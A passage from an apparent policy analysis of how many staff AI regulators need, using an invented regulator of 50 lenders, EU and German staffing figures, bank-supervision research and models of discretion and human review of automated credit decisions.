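Compared with 14 audits, nine deep audits avoid the work of opening five but more than double the reading. Doing 28 shallow audits reduces the reading somewhat but doubles the work of opening audits. The 14-audit plan takes less staff time than the nine-audit plan unless opening an audit takes more than about 175 person-days, and less than the 28-audit plan unless opening one takes fewer than 12.5 person-days. Total staff time hardly changes between 11 and 14 audits, so a regulator doesn't need to worry about the exact mix of number and depth.

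The regulator can save more staff by cutting the fixed time it takes to open each audit. If every licence required lenders to keep their logs in one format and give auditors standing access, opening an audit might take ten days instead of 60. The 28 shallow audits would then need 4.6 staff, slightly fewer than the 4.7 needed for the 14 audits. Drawing names with replacement, by contrast, raises the number of audits from 14 to 16 and the staff needed from 8.2 to 9.4.

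### Costs beyond the audits

Lenders that try to comply still make mistakes, and some will dispute the auditors' findings. Suppose that three of the 14 audits lead to formal investigations of 120 person-days each, and that one of those goes to court, which takes another 200 person-days. If the same 8.2 people do this work, they have 1,085 days left for auditing, enough for nine audits. Nine audits at d = 0.6 are below the deterrence threshold, so in the model all 50 lenders start violating again. A regulator that has only enough staff for its audits can therefore lose its deterrent when it has to investigate and litigate. A single vacancy would have the same effect, because even the cheapest plan in the table needs eight people.

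The invented regulator therefore has to budget for 2,205 person-days. Fifteen days of training a year leave each person 185 days for casework, which raises the requirement to 11.9 people. If 15% of posts are empty on average, it needs 14 posts to keep 11.9 filled. That is 70% more than the original estimate of 8.2, for the same number of audits.

The German bill shows a similar pattern with real tasks. It assigns 43 posts to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which becomes Germany's main authority for AI. Converted at 200 days per post, the bill's estimates come to 17.8 posts for market surveillance, the work closest to auditing, 5.8 for complaints and 1.7 for fine proceedings. Most of the rest are for tests of high-risk systems, a coordination centre and a sandbox where companies can try out AI systems under supervision.

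*Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026), the budget committee's report on the same bill, raises the Bundesnetzagentur's requirement to 45 posts, of which 35.2 are for specialists and 9.8 for support services. Staff, equipment and overheads, including the support services, cost €6.6 million a year, or about €187,000 per specialist. Running costs for IT, the sandbox and a link to the EU's database add €6.5 million a year, and one-off costs come to €7 million. The government also expects to pay outside experts at first, because its own staff often know AI broadly but lack the specialised knowledge that particular products require.

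At the German price, 11.9 working staff would cost the invented regulator €2.2 million a year. The regulator would also need a secure system for storing and searching the lenders' logs, but not a sandbox. If tools cost half as much as staff, the total is about €3.3 million a year, or €67,000 per lender if funded by a levy. Fees for private auditors would be extra. For comparison, the violations that the audits deter would be worth €100 million a year to the 50 lenders.

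The time per audit is the weakest estimate in this budget. The German government mostly declined to give times per case, because no comparable work had been done before, cases differed too much, and a typical figure would have been falsely precise. The same objections apply to the invented 60 days and half a day per file. A new regulator could keep timesheets for its first three or four audits and recalculate before it asks for permanent posts.

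### What real regulators have

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. It had 125 staff in late 2025 and a goal of 140, according to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt's *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). By the spring of 2026 it had more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a reply to the European Parliament reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In August a Commission official put the total at about 145, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

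The total is a poor guide to enforcement capacity, because some of the Office's six units promote AI rather than police it. When the Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, the safety unit, which evaluates models, had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that same week that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them were new and joined the safety unit, it should have roughly doubled. But a New York Times report from late September, cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), still put the unit at about 40.

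Outside estimates of how many staff the Office needs are several times higher, though they count different things. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models proposed 100 people for the safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act. The fair comparison is therefore 40 with 100, and comparing the Office's 145 staff with the 200 makes the gap look too small. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

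On 29 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models, and another, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If 30 replies each took 20 person-days to read, check and pursue, the copyright set would occupy three people for a year. Checking the technical answers would take much longer. METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, employs 30 people and works almost entirely on the risks from AI agents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers report about their computing use and evaluation results. At present the most demanding duties in the Act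 depend on the providers' own declarations.

The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) turned Germany's implementing bill into binding law on 22 July 2026. Estimates of the staff who will enforce it vary. An earlier draft proposed 100 full-time posts for the national authority. Bitkom, a German industry association, cites just over 60 additional staff and argues that the authorities can cope only if they use AI extensively themselves. That figure is roughly the number of specialist posts that the budget committee lists at five federal bodies, and it leaves out the 16 federal states and BaFin, the financial regulator. Converting all the working time in the March bill into posts gives about 327, of which 231 are in the states. The state figure is an extrapolation from a survey of states that do 76.5% of state-level market surveillance.

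BaFin is the closest real counterpart to the invented regulator. Its share of the working time comes to 19.6 posts, for reading documents, inspecting firms, investigating violations and checking that firms correct them. If a BaFin audit took as much staff time as one by the invented regulator, and BaFin's staff did nothing else, they could carry out 33 a year. The bill makes BaFin responsible for AI at 25 categories of financial firm, including banks, insurers and payment companies, so 33 audits would leave most firms unvisited each year. BaFin has time to prepare because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

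Approved posts are also hard to fill. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base pay for senior technical roles:

| Employer | Annual base pay in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000–175,000 |
| METR | 200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | 241,000–422,000, with some roles above 724,000 |

Low taxes on EU salaries narrow the gap in pay a little. But Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found in September 2025 that pay was only part of the difficulty. Recruitment took months, and candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff have to be EU citizens, and there was pressure to balance nationalities. The safety unit still had no head, and the post of lead scientific adviser was still empty nine months after applications closed.

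The British institute, which tests advanced models but enforces no law, had about 250 staff by August 2025, some 90 of them technical. It could pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. It began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, and the autumn 2026 budget gave it another £120 million, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The comparison suggests that a regulator short of technical staff should ask for freedom over pay and nationality when it asks for more posts, because new posts under the old hiring rules may just stay vacant.

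### Where the reviewers' time does most good

The 8.2 auditors are enough only because their job is to deter violations. If a regulator expected reviewers to correct the decisions themselves, it would need far more of them. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives the smallest share of a system's outputs that reviewers have to check to reach a quality target:

(target − raw success rate) / ((1 − raw success rate) × share of errors that reviewers catch).

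If a system is right 55% of the time and the target is 80%, reviewers who catch 65% of errors must check 85% of all outputs. Even a good system needs a lot of checking. Suppose that one of the invented lenders decides 100,000 applications a year, 99% of them lawfully, and that the regulator wants 99.5%. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors would have to check 62.5% of the decisions. At half a day each, that would take 156 full-time staff for one lender.

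Correction also distorts the evidence about the system. In another of Azevedo's examples, a system succeeds 66.7% of the time, reviewers catch 70% of its errors, and the final output is right 90% of the time. Anyone who sees only the corrected output will overestimate the system's success rate by 35%. Logs must therefore record both the system's original recommendation and the final decision, or a lender with diligent reviewers could win more freedom for a mediocre model.

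Azevedo's model also implies that, when oversight is limited, most of the supervised workload should be tasks that the system gets right about 75% of the time. Reviewers seldom find errors in tasks it nearly always gets right, and they end up redoing most of the work on tasks it usually gets wrong. The 75% figure depends on the assumption that the cost of oversight rises with the square of its intensity, and the support for it comes mainly from simulations. The model also treats all errors as equally harmful, whereas a regulator of lenders would give more weight to a wrongly refused mortgage than to a wrongly refused store card.

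Choosing files where faults are most likely can substantially reduce the staff needed. If faults cluster near the cut-off score, so that reading 23 files from there is as effective as reading 115 chosen without targeting, the 14 audits take 5.0 staff instead of 8.2. Reading another 23 files from elsewhere raises that to 5.8. The saving depends on the auditors being right about where the faults are.

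*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) provides good experimental evidence on what happens when inspectors cannot use such knowledge. Working with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, the researchers roughly doubled how often inspectors visited a random half of 960 industrial plants, and assigned the extra visits at random. The treated plants were more than twice as likely to receive an inspection and a citation for breaking pollution standards, but their compliance rose only slightly, and their average emissions did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

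Through the additional visits, the regulator found many ordinary violators but no additional extreme ones, and it reserved its costly penalties for plants that exceeded the standard several times over. In terms of the deterrence condition, the experiment raised the audit rate a, but the fine F stayed close to zero for most plants, and doubling a does little when F is that low.

Duflo and colleagues then used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator chose its own targets. It concentrated on the plants it suspected. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest could expect up to ten. In the model, an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. This estimate is less certain than the finding that random visits achieved little, which came directly from comparing two groups. The regulator also had poor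 information about pollution, and the model implies that better monitoring would have cut emissions further.

The case for random audits of lenders still holds, because the invented €10 million fine applies to violations of any size. But the result is a reason not to spend new money on random audits where ordinary violators go unpunished. A regulator that already meets its threshold could keep the 14 random draws and let its auditors pick four more lenders on suspicion. Those four audits would take 470 person-days, or a little over two staff.

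### From audits to permanent supervisors

Banking has the best records of how supervisors spend their time. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2022) studies the hours that Federal Reserve supervisors logged at individual banks. Supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them, so heavy supervision and high risk appear together, and simple comparisons would mislead. The paper therefore estimates a model that separates the effect of the hours from supervisors' reasons for assigning them. It finds that supervision significantly reduced bank risk. It also finds large economies of scale, so a bank ten times as big needs less than ten times the hours. In file sampling, the number of files to check likewise grows more slowly than the total number of files.

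After the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors spent more of their time on the largest banks. The model implies that this raised average risk across all banks, because the smaller ones got less attention. The shift may still have been right, because the failure of a very large bank does so much damage. But it shows that a regulator with a fixed staff can supervise some firms more closely only by supervising others less closely. These results depend on the model's account of how supervisors allocate their time, which no experiment has tested as Duflo and colleagues tested inspections.

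The most intensive form of this supervision assigns a firm its own permanent team of supervisors. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight largest American bank groups, according to *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2015), by Eisenbach and colleagues. That is 120 to 160 people in total, about the size of the EU AI Office. These supervisors spent much of their time on internal reports that the banks sent daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly, and regularly met bank staff at every level up to the board. A dedicated team can also work from outside the firm's offices. One American bank regulator stations people permanently at large banks, but British regulators generally do not.

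A permanent team would be a waste for most of the 50 invented lenders, since an occasional audit deters them at much lower cost. It makes sense where even annual audits cannot deter violations. Suppose that three of the lenders are so large that a violation would earn each of them €100 million a year. Annual audits deter gains of only up to €15 million, but a permanent team that would find a violation with probability 0.95 deters gains of up to €190 million. Assigning five supervisors to each of the three would add 15 people, more than doubling the regulator's working staff, and the other 47 lenders would still need 14 audits.

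Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets a similar but broader test. Governments should give officials wide powers to demand information, and wide discretion over how to use them, only where supervision can achieve the goal, no other kind of regulation can, and the goal matters more than the risks of that discretion. Wills argues that developers of the most advanced AI models meet the test. One risk is that supervisors who work beside a firm's staff for years come to see things as the firm does, or hope for a job there. Wills lists remedies from banking and nuclear power, including moving supervisors to another firm at least every five years and making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised. These remedies also take staff time. A team of 15 on a five-year rotation replaces three people a year, and if each newcomer needs six months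 to learn how the firm works, the team loses the equivalent of one and a half people, or a tenth of its capacity.

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Three to six American companies work at the frontier, so giving each a team of the size the Federal Reserve used would take 45 to 120 people. The EU AI Office took about two years to build a safety unit of 40, and at that pace the American government would have 30 evaluators after those 18 months. The UK institute had 90 technical staff after a similar period, which shows that a government can hire faster if it first changes its rules on pay and nationality.

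## Deciding how much discretion the regulator can afford to grant

The invented regulator's 8.2 auditors enforce a law that requires a person to review each application before a refusal but lets the lender decide how to do the review. One lender may ask a loan officer to reread the whole file, while another sends doubtful cases to a committee and gives the rest a quick look. Lenders may well choose better than a legislature would, because they know which of their applications are hard to judge. But an auditor has to learn each lender's procedure before judging whether its staff followed it, and will sometimes judge wrongly.

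Suppose the law instead required a named employee to fill in a standard form before every refusal. Opening an audit then takes 20 days instead of 60, and reading a file takes 0.1 day instead of half a day. Reviewers notice 95% of missing checks instead of 80%, so they need to read 96 files per audit for a detection probability of 0.6. The 14 audits take 414 person-days, or 2.1 staff. At the other extreme, the law might require only that lenders treat refused applicants fairly. If auditors then need a full day per file and recognise half of the unfair refusals, they have to read 183 files per audit for the same detection probability.

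| What the invented law requires | Days to open an audit | Days per file | Sensitivity | Files for d = 0.6 | Staff for 14 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee completes a standard form | 20 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 96 | 2.1 |
| A person reviews the case in a way the lender chooses | 60 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 115 | 8.2 |
| The lender treats the applicant fairly | 60 | 1 | 0.50 | 183 | 17.0 |

Letting lenders choose the form of the review therefore has to be worth about six staff-years annually. At the German cost of €187,000 per specialist, that is €1.15 million a year, or €23,000 per lender, which is cheap. If each lender refuses 50,000 applicants a year, giving lenders this choice pays for itself once it saves 46 cents per refusal, which is less than the cost of a minute of a loan officer's time.

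Money is the right measure only if the regulator can use it to hire auditors. Suppose that hiring difficulties leave it with five, who have 1,000 audit days between them. That is too few for even the cheapest plan for auditing reviews that lenders design themselves, so the regulator could not deter lenders from skipping the reviews altogether. The same five auditors could enforce the standard form in less than half their time.

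A regulator could also grant discretion only to lenders that pay for the extra supervision. If ten of the 50 lenders accept, the regulator needs three audits in that group and 12 among the rest, which together take 3.5 staff. The extra 1.5 staff would cost each of the ten about €27,000 a year. The lenders most eager to pay may be those that gain most from violations, so the regulator should expect to audit that group at a higher rate.

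### What lenders know and what they want

Economists often model discretion as a set of permitted choices. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) trace this approach to Holmström (1984) in *Unpacking the Black Box*. In their model, the agent is a lender and the principal is a regulator. The lender knows something the regulator does not and wants something slightly different. The regulator cannot pay the lender to behave well but can limit its choices. The usual solution is to rule out some choices while leaving the lender enough room to use what it knows.

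For example, suppose the right ceiling on loan repayments is anywhere between 30% and 40% of a borrower's income, depending on a lender's customers, and only the lender knows the right figure. Lenders earn more from larger loans, so each wants a ceiling two percentage points above the right one. If the regulator fixes the ceiling at 35%, the average squared error is 8.3. If it lets lenders choose freely, they always choose two points too high, for a squared error of 4. The best policy is to let them choose any ceiling up to 38%, which lowers the average to 2.9. This limit falls by one point for each additional point lenders want. Once they want five points too much, the limit is 35% and every lender chooses it, so discretion gives the same result as a fixed ceiling.

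Legislatures face the same choice. Epstein and O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) explains when the US Congress writes detailed policy itself and when it leaves the details to an agency. Congress delegates more where it lacks expertise, and less where it expects the agency to pursue different aims, as when the other party holds the White House. Caputo's *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) cites the book on expertise and draws a further lesson from administrative law. Judges who cannot tell whether an agency made the right decision can still check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, rather than plausible ones made up afterwards. A regulator that doesn't understand a credit model can check a lender's records in much the same way.

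Capacity complicates this account. Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (2004) considers officials who cannot reliably carry out what they intend. Such officials have less reason to try to obey the law, because they may break it anyway. The officials correspond to deployers here, and a lender that cannot fully control its AI system is in their position. Suppose that a lender trying to follow a narrow rule still breaks it by accident in 30% of years, earns nothing from the accident and faces the usual €10 million fine if an auditor finds it. Trying to comply now removes only 70% of the risk of a fine, and the deterrence condition becomes

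a × d × (0.7 × F + G) ≥ G.

The regulator then needs 19 audits instead of 14. A wider rule that lenders could reliably follow would bring the number back to 14.

Inaccurate auditors have a similar effect. If auditors applying the fairness standard wrongly fault one in five of the lawful lenders they visit, lenders that comply can still be fined, and the threshold rises to 20 audits. At 243 days each, the audits would require 24 staff.

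A regulator should therefore distinguish how wide a rule is from how vague it is, because discretion is hardest to monitor when its limits are unclear. Deployers with little control over their systems need room for error, and a regulator with few staff needs a limit that an auditor can check quickly. A repayment ceiling of 38% meets both needs, since it leaves lenders eight points of freedom and an auditor can verify it from a single number in the file.

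### Simple models or simple descriptions

A credit model can have hundreds of variables. Legislators could require lenders to use models simple enough for the regulator to read in full, such as a formula with five variables. Blattner and colleagues compare this with letting lenders use complex models and applying restrictions only to a simple description of each model.

In their model, the description comes from a linear regression of the lender's credit scores on a few variables. The regulator dictates the regression's slopes, which show how strongly scores rise or fall with each variable on average. The lender can then choose any scoring function whose description matches, so it retains discretion over the part of the score that the description doesn't capture.

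One of the paper's examples uses two facts about an applicant, a past default and a credit line secured on a home. The credit line is a good sign in normal times but a bad one in a downturn. The lender cares about average results, so it wants to count the credit line in the applicant's favour. The regulator worries about downturns and wants to count it against the applicant. A description based on the credit line removes this disagreement, whereas one based on past defaults settles the overall level of risk but leaves the lender free to treat the credit line as it wishes.

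Blattner and colleagues derive a general condition from this. Call the difference between the score the lender prefers and the score the regulator prefers the disagreement. The regulator should allow complex models if

error in describing the disagreement < error in describing the regulator's own preferred score.

Both errors are averages of squared differences, and both descriptions use only a few variables. The left side is the harm the lender can still do without the regulator seeing it, and the right side is the accuracy everyone loses when the law requires a simple model. Requiring simple models is better only if the conflict of interest is large or complicated, or if a simple model predicts nearly as well as a complex one. The requirement can also create a conflict. If the lender and the regulator agree on each applicant's risk but care about different groups of applicants, a flexible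 model suits them both, while a simple one has to favour accuracy for one group over another.

The condition also determines what the description should contain. The regulator does better with the variables that best predict the disagreement than with those that account for most of the model's behaviour, which many tools for explaining AI models select. If the regulator worries about unequal treatment of minorities, it does better with the variables that best predict who belongs to a minority, even if they are poor predictors of who will repay.

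Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 American credit files of borrowers who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained models on 80% of the files to predict repayment from 518 variables and measured the results on the rest. An applicant got credit if the predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The descriptions and the simple models each used five variables.

| Model | Approval gap between majority and minority, percentage points | Mean squared error in predicting repayment |
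|---|---|---|
| Complex, unregulated | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.114 |
| Complex, with a general description | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex, with a targeted description | About 0 | 0.103 |

The targeted description reduced the approval gap to nearly zero and left the model more accurate than either simple model. This is good evidence that lawmakers needn't ban complex models to control them, though the result holds only at the 85% cut-off. The gap in average scores was still four percentage points, slightly more than under the regulator's simple model. That matters if lenders also use the scores to set interest rates or credit limits.

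In a second test, the regulator cared only about a downturn in which every applicant recently rejected by another lender would default. The targeted description cut the downturn error from 0.178 to 0.156, close to the 0.151 of the regulator's ideal model. The lender, which in this test gave the downturn a weight of 20%, would prefer that outcome to the regulator's simple model. But it would do even better with a simple model of its own choosing, so lenders may not always welcome the arrangement.

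Targeted descriptions would save the hypothetical regulator much reading. If checking one takes five person-days, the regulator could check all 50 lenders every year with 1.3 staff. But a description reveals only the conflict the regulator had in mind when choosing the variables, and it doesn't show whether a person reviewed each refusal. The regulator also needs to know the group of each applicant in a sample, which the researchers had to infer from names and addresses. A lender might also describe one model and use another, so auditors would have to compare the description with logged scores. In the theory, the regulator knows as much as the lender about the population of borrowers, but a real lender usually has better data.

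### How many decisions to leave unreviewed

Lenders also want to decide for themselves how many of the system's decisions an employee should check. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a cost model for an organisation that faces this choice with its own AI agent. Let u be the share of decisions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one, and h the expected harm from leaving one unreviewed. The average cost per decision is

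T(u) = c × (1 − u) + h × u × (1 + β × u).

The number β measures how errors spread. A wrong refusal may enter an applicant's credit record, where another unsupervised system reads it and refuses the applicant again. The more decisions go unreviewed, the further such errors travel. If β is zero, the cost changes in a straight line with u, so the organisation should review everything when h exceeds c and nothing when it doesn't. If β is positive, the cost curve can have its lowest point in between, at

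u = (c − h) / (2 × β × h).

Take a review cost of €10 and β = 1.5.

| Expected harm per unreviewed decision | Best share to review | Cost at that share | Cost if nobody reviews | Cost if staff review everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €3 | 22% | €7.28 | €7.50 | €10 |
| €5 | 67% | €9.17 | €12.50 | €10 |
| €8 | 92% | €9.92 | €20.00 | €10 |

When the harm is below €2.50, it is best to review no decisions, and when it is €10 or more, it is best to review them all. Between these limits, reviewing the ideal share saves at most 15% compared with reviewing all decisions or none, whichever is better. A regulator that cannot estimate the ideal share therefore loses little by sorting decisions into two classes, one in which lenders must review every decision and one in which they need not review any.

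The regulator loses more by putting a decision in the wrong class, especially if it underestimates the harm. If the true harm is €8 and the regulator believes it is €3, the 22% review rate costs €15.70 per decision instead of €9.92. If the true harm is €3 and the regulator believes it is €8, each decision costs €9.45 instead of €7.28. So uncertainty about harm is a reason to start with more review.

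The model also shows why a regulator should not let lenders choose how many decisions to review. A wrongful refusal might cost the lender €2 in lost business and the applicant €6. A lender that counted only its own loss would review nothing, although the total harm of €8 justifies reviewing 92% of decisions.

All of these numbers are illustrative. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the parameters, and they call for measurements of h and β in a real deployment. The model also assumes that a reviewer prevents all the harm from a faulty decision. If the organisation has too few people to meet the model's target, it has to hire reviewers, accept the harm or, where the harm is serious, let the system decide fewer cases.

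### Starting with principles or with rules

Legislators who regulate a new technology have to decide how specific to make their requirements before anyone knows much about the technology. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for the developers of the most advanced AI systems. A principle might require that systems be safe and secure, while a rule might require a particular test for dangerous capabilities. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, but they go out of date more easily and encourage box-ticking.

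"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's capacity. The requirements should become more rule-like as knowledge grows. A detailed rule written too early might lock in a poor safety practice, and developers are in the best position to invent better ones.

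One objection is that starting with the fairness principle requires the most monitoring when the regulator has the least capacity. In the invented case, the principle takes eight times as many auditors as the standard form. A regulator with five auditors could not enforce it, and lenders would learn in the meantime that violations go unpunished. On this view, regulators with few auditors should start with rules they can enforce and loosen them as they hire more.

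Schuett and colleagues base their advice on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that safety practices are new, that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that companies can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if these assumptions do not hold. They are plausible for frontier developers, because a small team of specialists can get to know each of the handful of companies, and these companies have large legal departments. The assumptions fit consumer lending badly, because lenders have used credit scores for decades, the main ways of mistreating applicants are familiar, and a regulator of 50 firms cannot talk at length with each.

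Even for frontier developers, the advice depends on the second and third steps being carried out. A legislature that adopts principles but doesn't fund the oversight leaves developers to regulate themselves. It could guard against this by setting a date on which a fixed rule replaces the principles unless the regulator has reached a stated number of staff.

Under fixed rules, a loan officer can complete the standard form in ten seconds without thinking about the applicant, a weakness that staffing figures don't reflect. Auditors will find 95% of the missing forms but none of these thoughtless reviews, because they check only whether the form was completed. Fixed rules need only 2.1 monitoring staff partly because that check is less valuable than checking whether the officer considered the applicant.

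A regulator can recover some of the value of discretion by allowing exceptions to the rule. Suppose lenders may depart from the standard form whenever they record the reason at the time, and they do so in 10% of decisions. A lender must then hide a violation affecting 1% of all decisions either among the ordinary files, where auditors find it easily, or among the exceptions, where it affects 10% of the files. Auditors who read 96 ordinary files and 11 exceptions in each audit have at least a 0.6 probability of detecting the violation wherever the lender hides it. At half a day per exception, the 14 audits require 2.5 staff. If lenders claimed exceptions for half of their decisions, auditors would have to read 57 exceptions per audit, and the audits would require 4.1 staff. The regulator should therefore cap the share of exceptions, and could raise the cap as it hires more staff.

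Schuett and colleagues allow for such mixtures, since they would already write some requirements as rules. For a new regulator, the duties to keep logs and report incidents are good candidates for rules, because an auditor can check them quickly and the logs and reports provide the evidence for judging compliance with the other requirements.

### The end of SR 11-7

American bank regulators have recently moved towards principles. From 2011, guidance called SR 11-7 set out how banks should manage the risks of the models they use, including lending models. Three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, cites supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as the reasons in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance to examiners on credit scoring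 models.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still recommends good practice: banks should test models before use, monitor them afterwards and have independent experts challenge them. But it contains no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Each bank judges which of its models are material, and may need to do little more than list the others and monitor their performance.

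Under the deterrence condition, no number of examinations would make a reluctant bank follow the guidance, because the fine for ignoring it is zero. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of models. Lending laws also apply as before. However, to use these powers, an examiner has to show that a bank's practice was unlawful or unsafe, which usually takes longer than pointing to a missing test.

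The agencies defend the flexibility on the ground that a practice suited to one bank may be wrong for another. This classical argument for delegation is persuasive for small banks, whose models seldom justify much of an examiner's time. It is less persuasive for the largest banks, because they have the most complicated models and it takes experienced examiners to judge whether their choices are adequate. According to Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies*, redundancies, retirements and voluntary departures had already reduced the number of such examiners. The OCC and another of the agencies had also proposed a higher bar for the formal warnings that examiners give banks, so the capacity to supervise banks was shrinking as their discretion grew.

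The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes this exclusion for leaving bankers to sort out many of the hardest questions themselves. Schuett and colleagues treat the same novelty as a reason for broad principles under close supervision. The agencies at first set out neither for these systems, offering only a general reminder that banks should govern them appropriately.

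By June, examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas, mostly to gather information, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that examiners were asking what limits banks place on AI agents and whether banks can audit the agents' decisions.

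On 4 November the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for examiners, which uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as federal agencies now do. The framework bases controls on the consequences of a failure rather than the system's sophistication, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). Its examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. Examiners may also consider whether a decision is reversible and how far the system acts alone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). This approach is sensible and agrees with the cost model, in which the harm from an unreviewed decision and the spread of errors determine how much review is worthwhile.

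The framework nevertheless takes a lot of time to apply. It has 16 components, sets no controls for any tier and leaves much to the examiner's judgement, as National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* also describes. An examiner who spent half a day on each component would need eight days to review one use of AI. A bank with 20 uses in the top two tiers would take 160 days, a third more than one of the invented regulator's audits. After the review, the examiner could act only on a breach of existing law or an unsafe practice, because the framework creates no new requirements.

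## Choosing when to check

The invented regulator's 14 audits cover decisions that lenders have already made. Its auditors could instead examine each credit model before a lender uses it, or wait for bad results and examine only the lenders that have them. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) compares these options. It separates two easily confused choices: which stage of a system's life a rule applies to, and at which stage the regulator checks compliance.

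A rule can apply to how a firm builds a system, to the finished system or to its results. The regulator can check compliance at that stage or later, but not earlier, which leaves six combinations. For lenders they might look like this:

| The rule applies to | Check before building | Check before use | Check after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the lender builds the model | To get a licence, the lender shows that its plans exclude forbidden variables | The lender submits evidence with the finished model that it used none | Auditors look for forbidden variables after complaints of unfair refusals |
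| The finished model | Impossible | The regulator runs the model on test applicants | Auditors ask whether faulty training caused a gap in approval rates |
| The model's results | Impossible | Impossible | The regulator compares actual approval rates |

Rules on how firms build a system usually take the fewest resources to check, but legislators have to write them before anyone has seen the data or the model. Rules on results are imprecise, because results also depend on who applies for loans and how the economy develops. Rules on the finished system address only what the firm controls. They are seldom possible for human decision-makers, since nobody can write down in advance how a loan officer will treat every applicant. But a regulator can run a model on thousands of test applicants, or on data from an imagined recession, before the model decides on a real applicant.

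### A lender with three policies

Gillis and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a lender that chooses among three policies. The risky policy gives credit to many borrowers, the conservative one only to very safe borrowers, and the imprecise one adds pointless noise. Payoffs depend on whether the economy turns out good or bad.

| Policy | Lender's profit (good / bad economy) | Regulator's utility (good / bad economy) | Visible result (good / bad economy) |
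|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 / 2 | 5 / −1 | Great / bad |
| Conservative | 4 / 1 | 2 / 2 | Good / good |
| Imprecise | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Bad / bad |

The lender gets a signal from its training data before choosing. The signal is favourable with probability 3/4, and the economy then turns out good with probability 2/3. Otherwise the signal is unfavourable and the economy is certain to be bad.

The lender earns most from the risky policy whether the economy is good or bad, so without regulation it always chooses that policy. Good and bad economies are equally likely overall, so the regulator's average utility is then (5 − 1) / 2 = 2. After a favourable signal, the regulator also prefers the risky policy, which gives it an average utility of 3, compared with 2 for the conservative policy. It prefers the conservative policy after an unfavourable signal, when the risky policy would give it −1.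 If the lender chose the regulator's preferred policy after each signal, the regulator's average utility would be 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 2 = 2.75.

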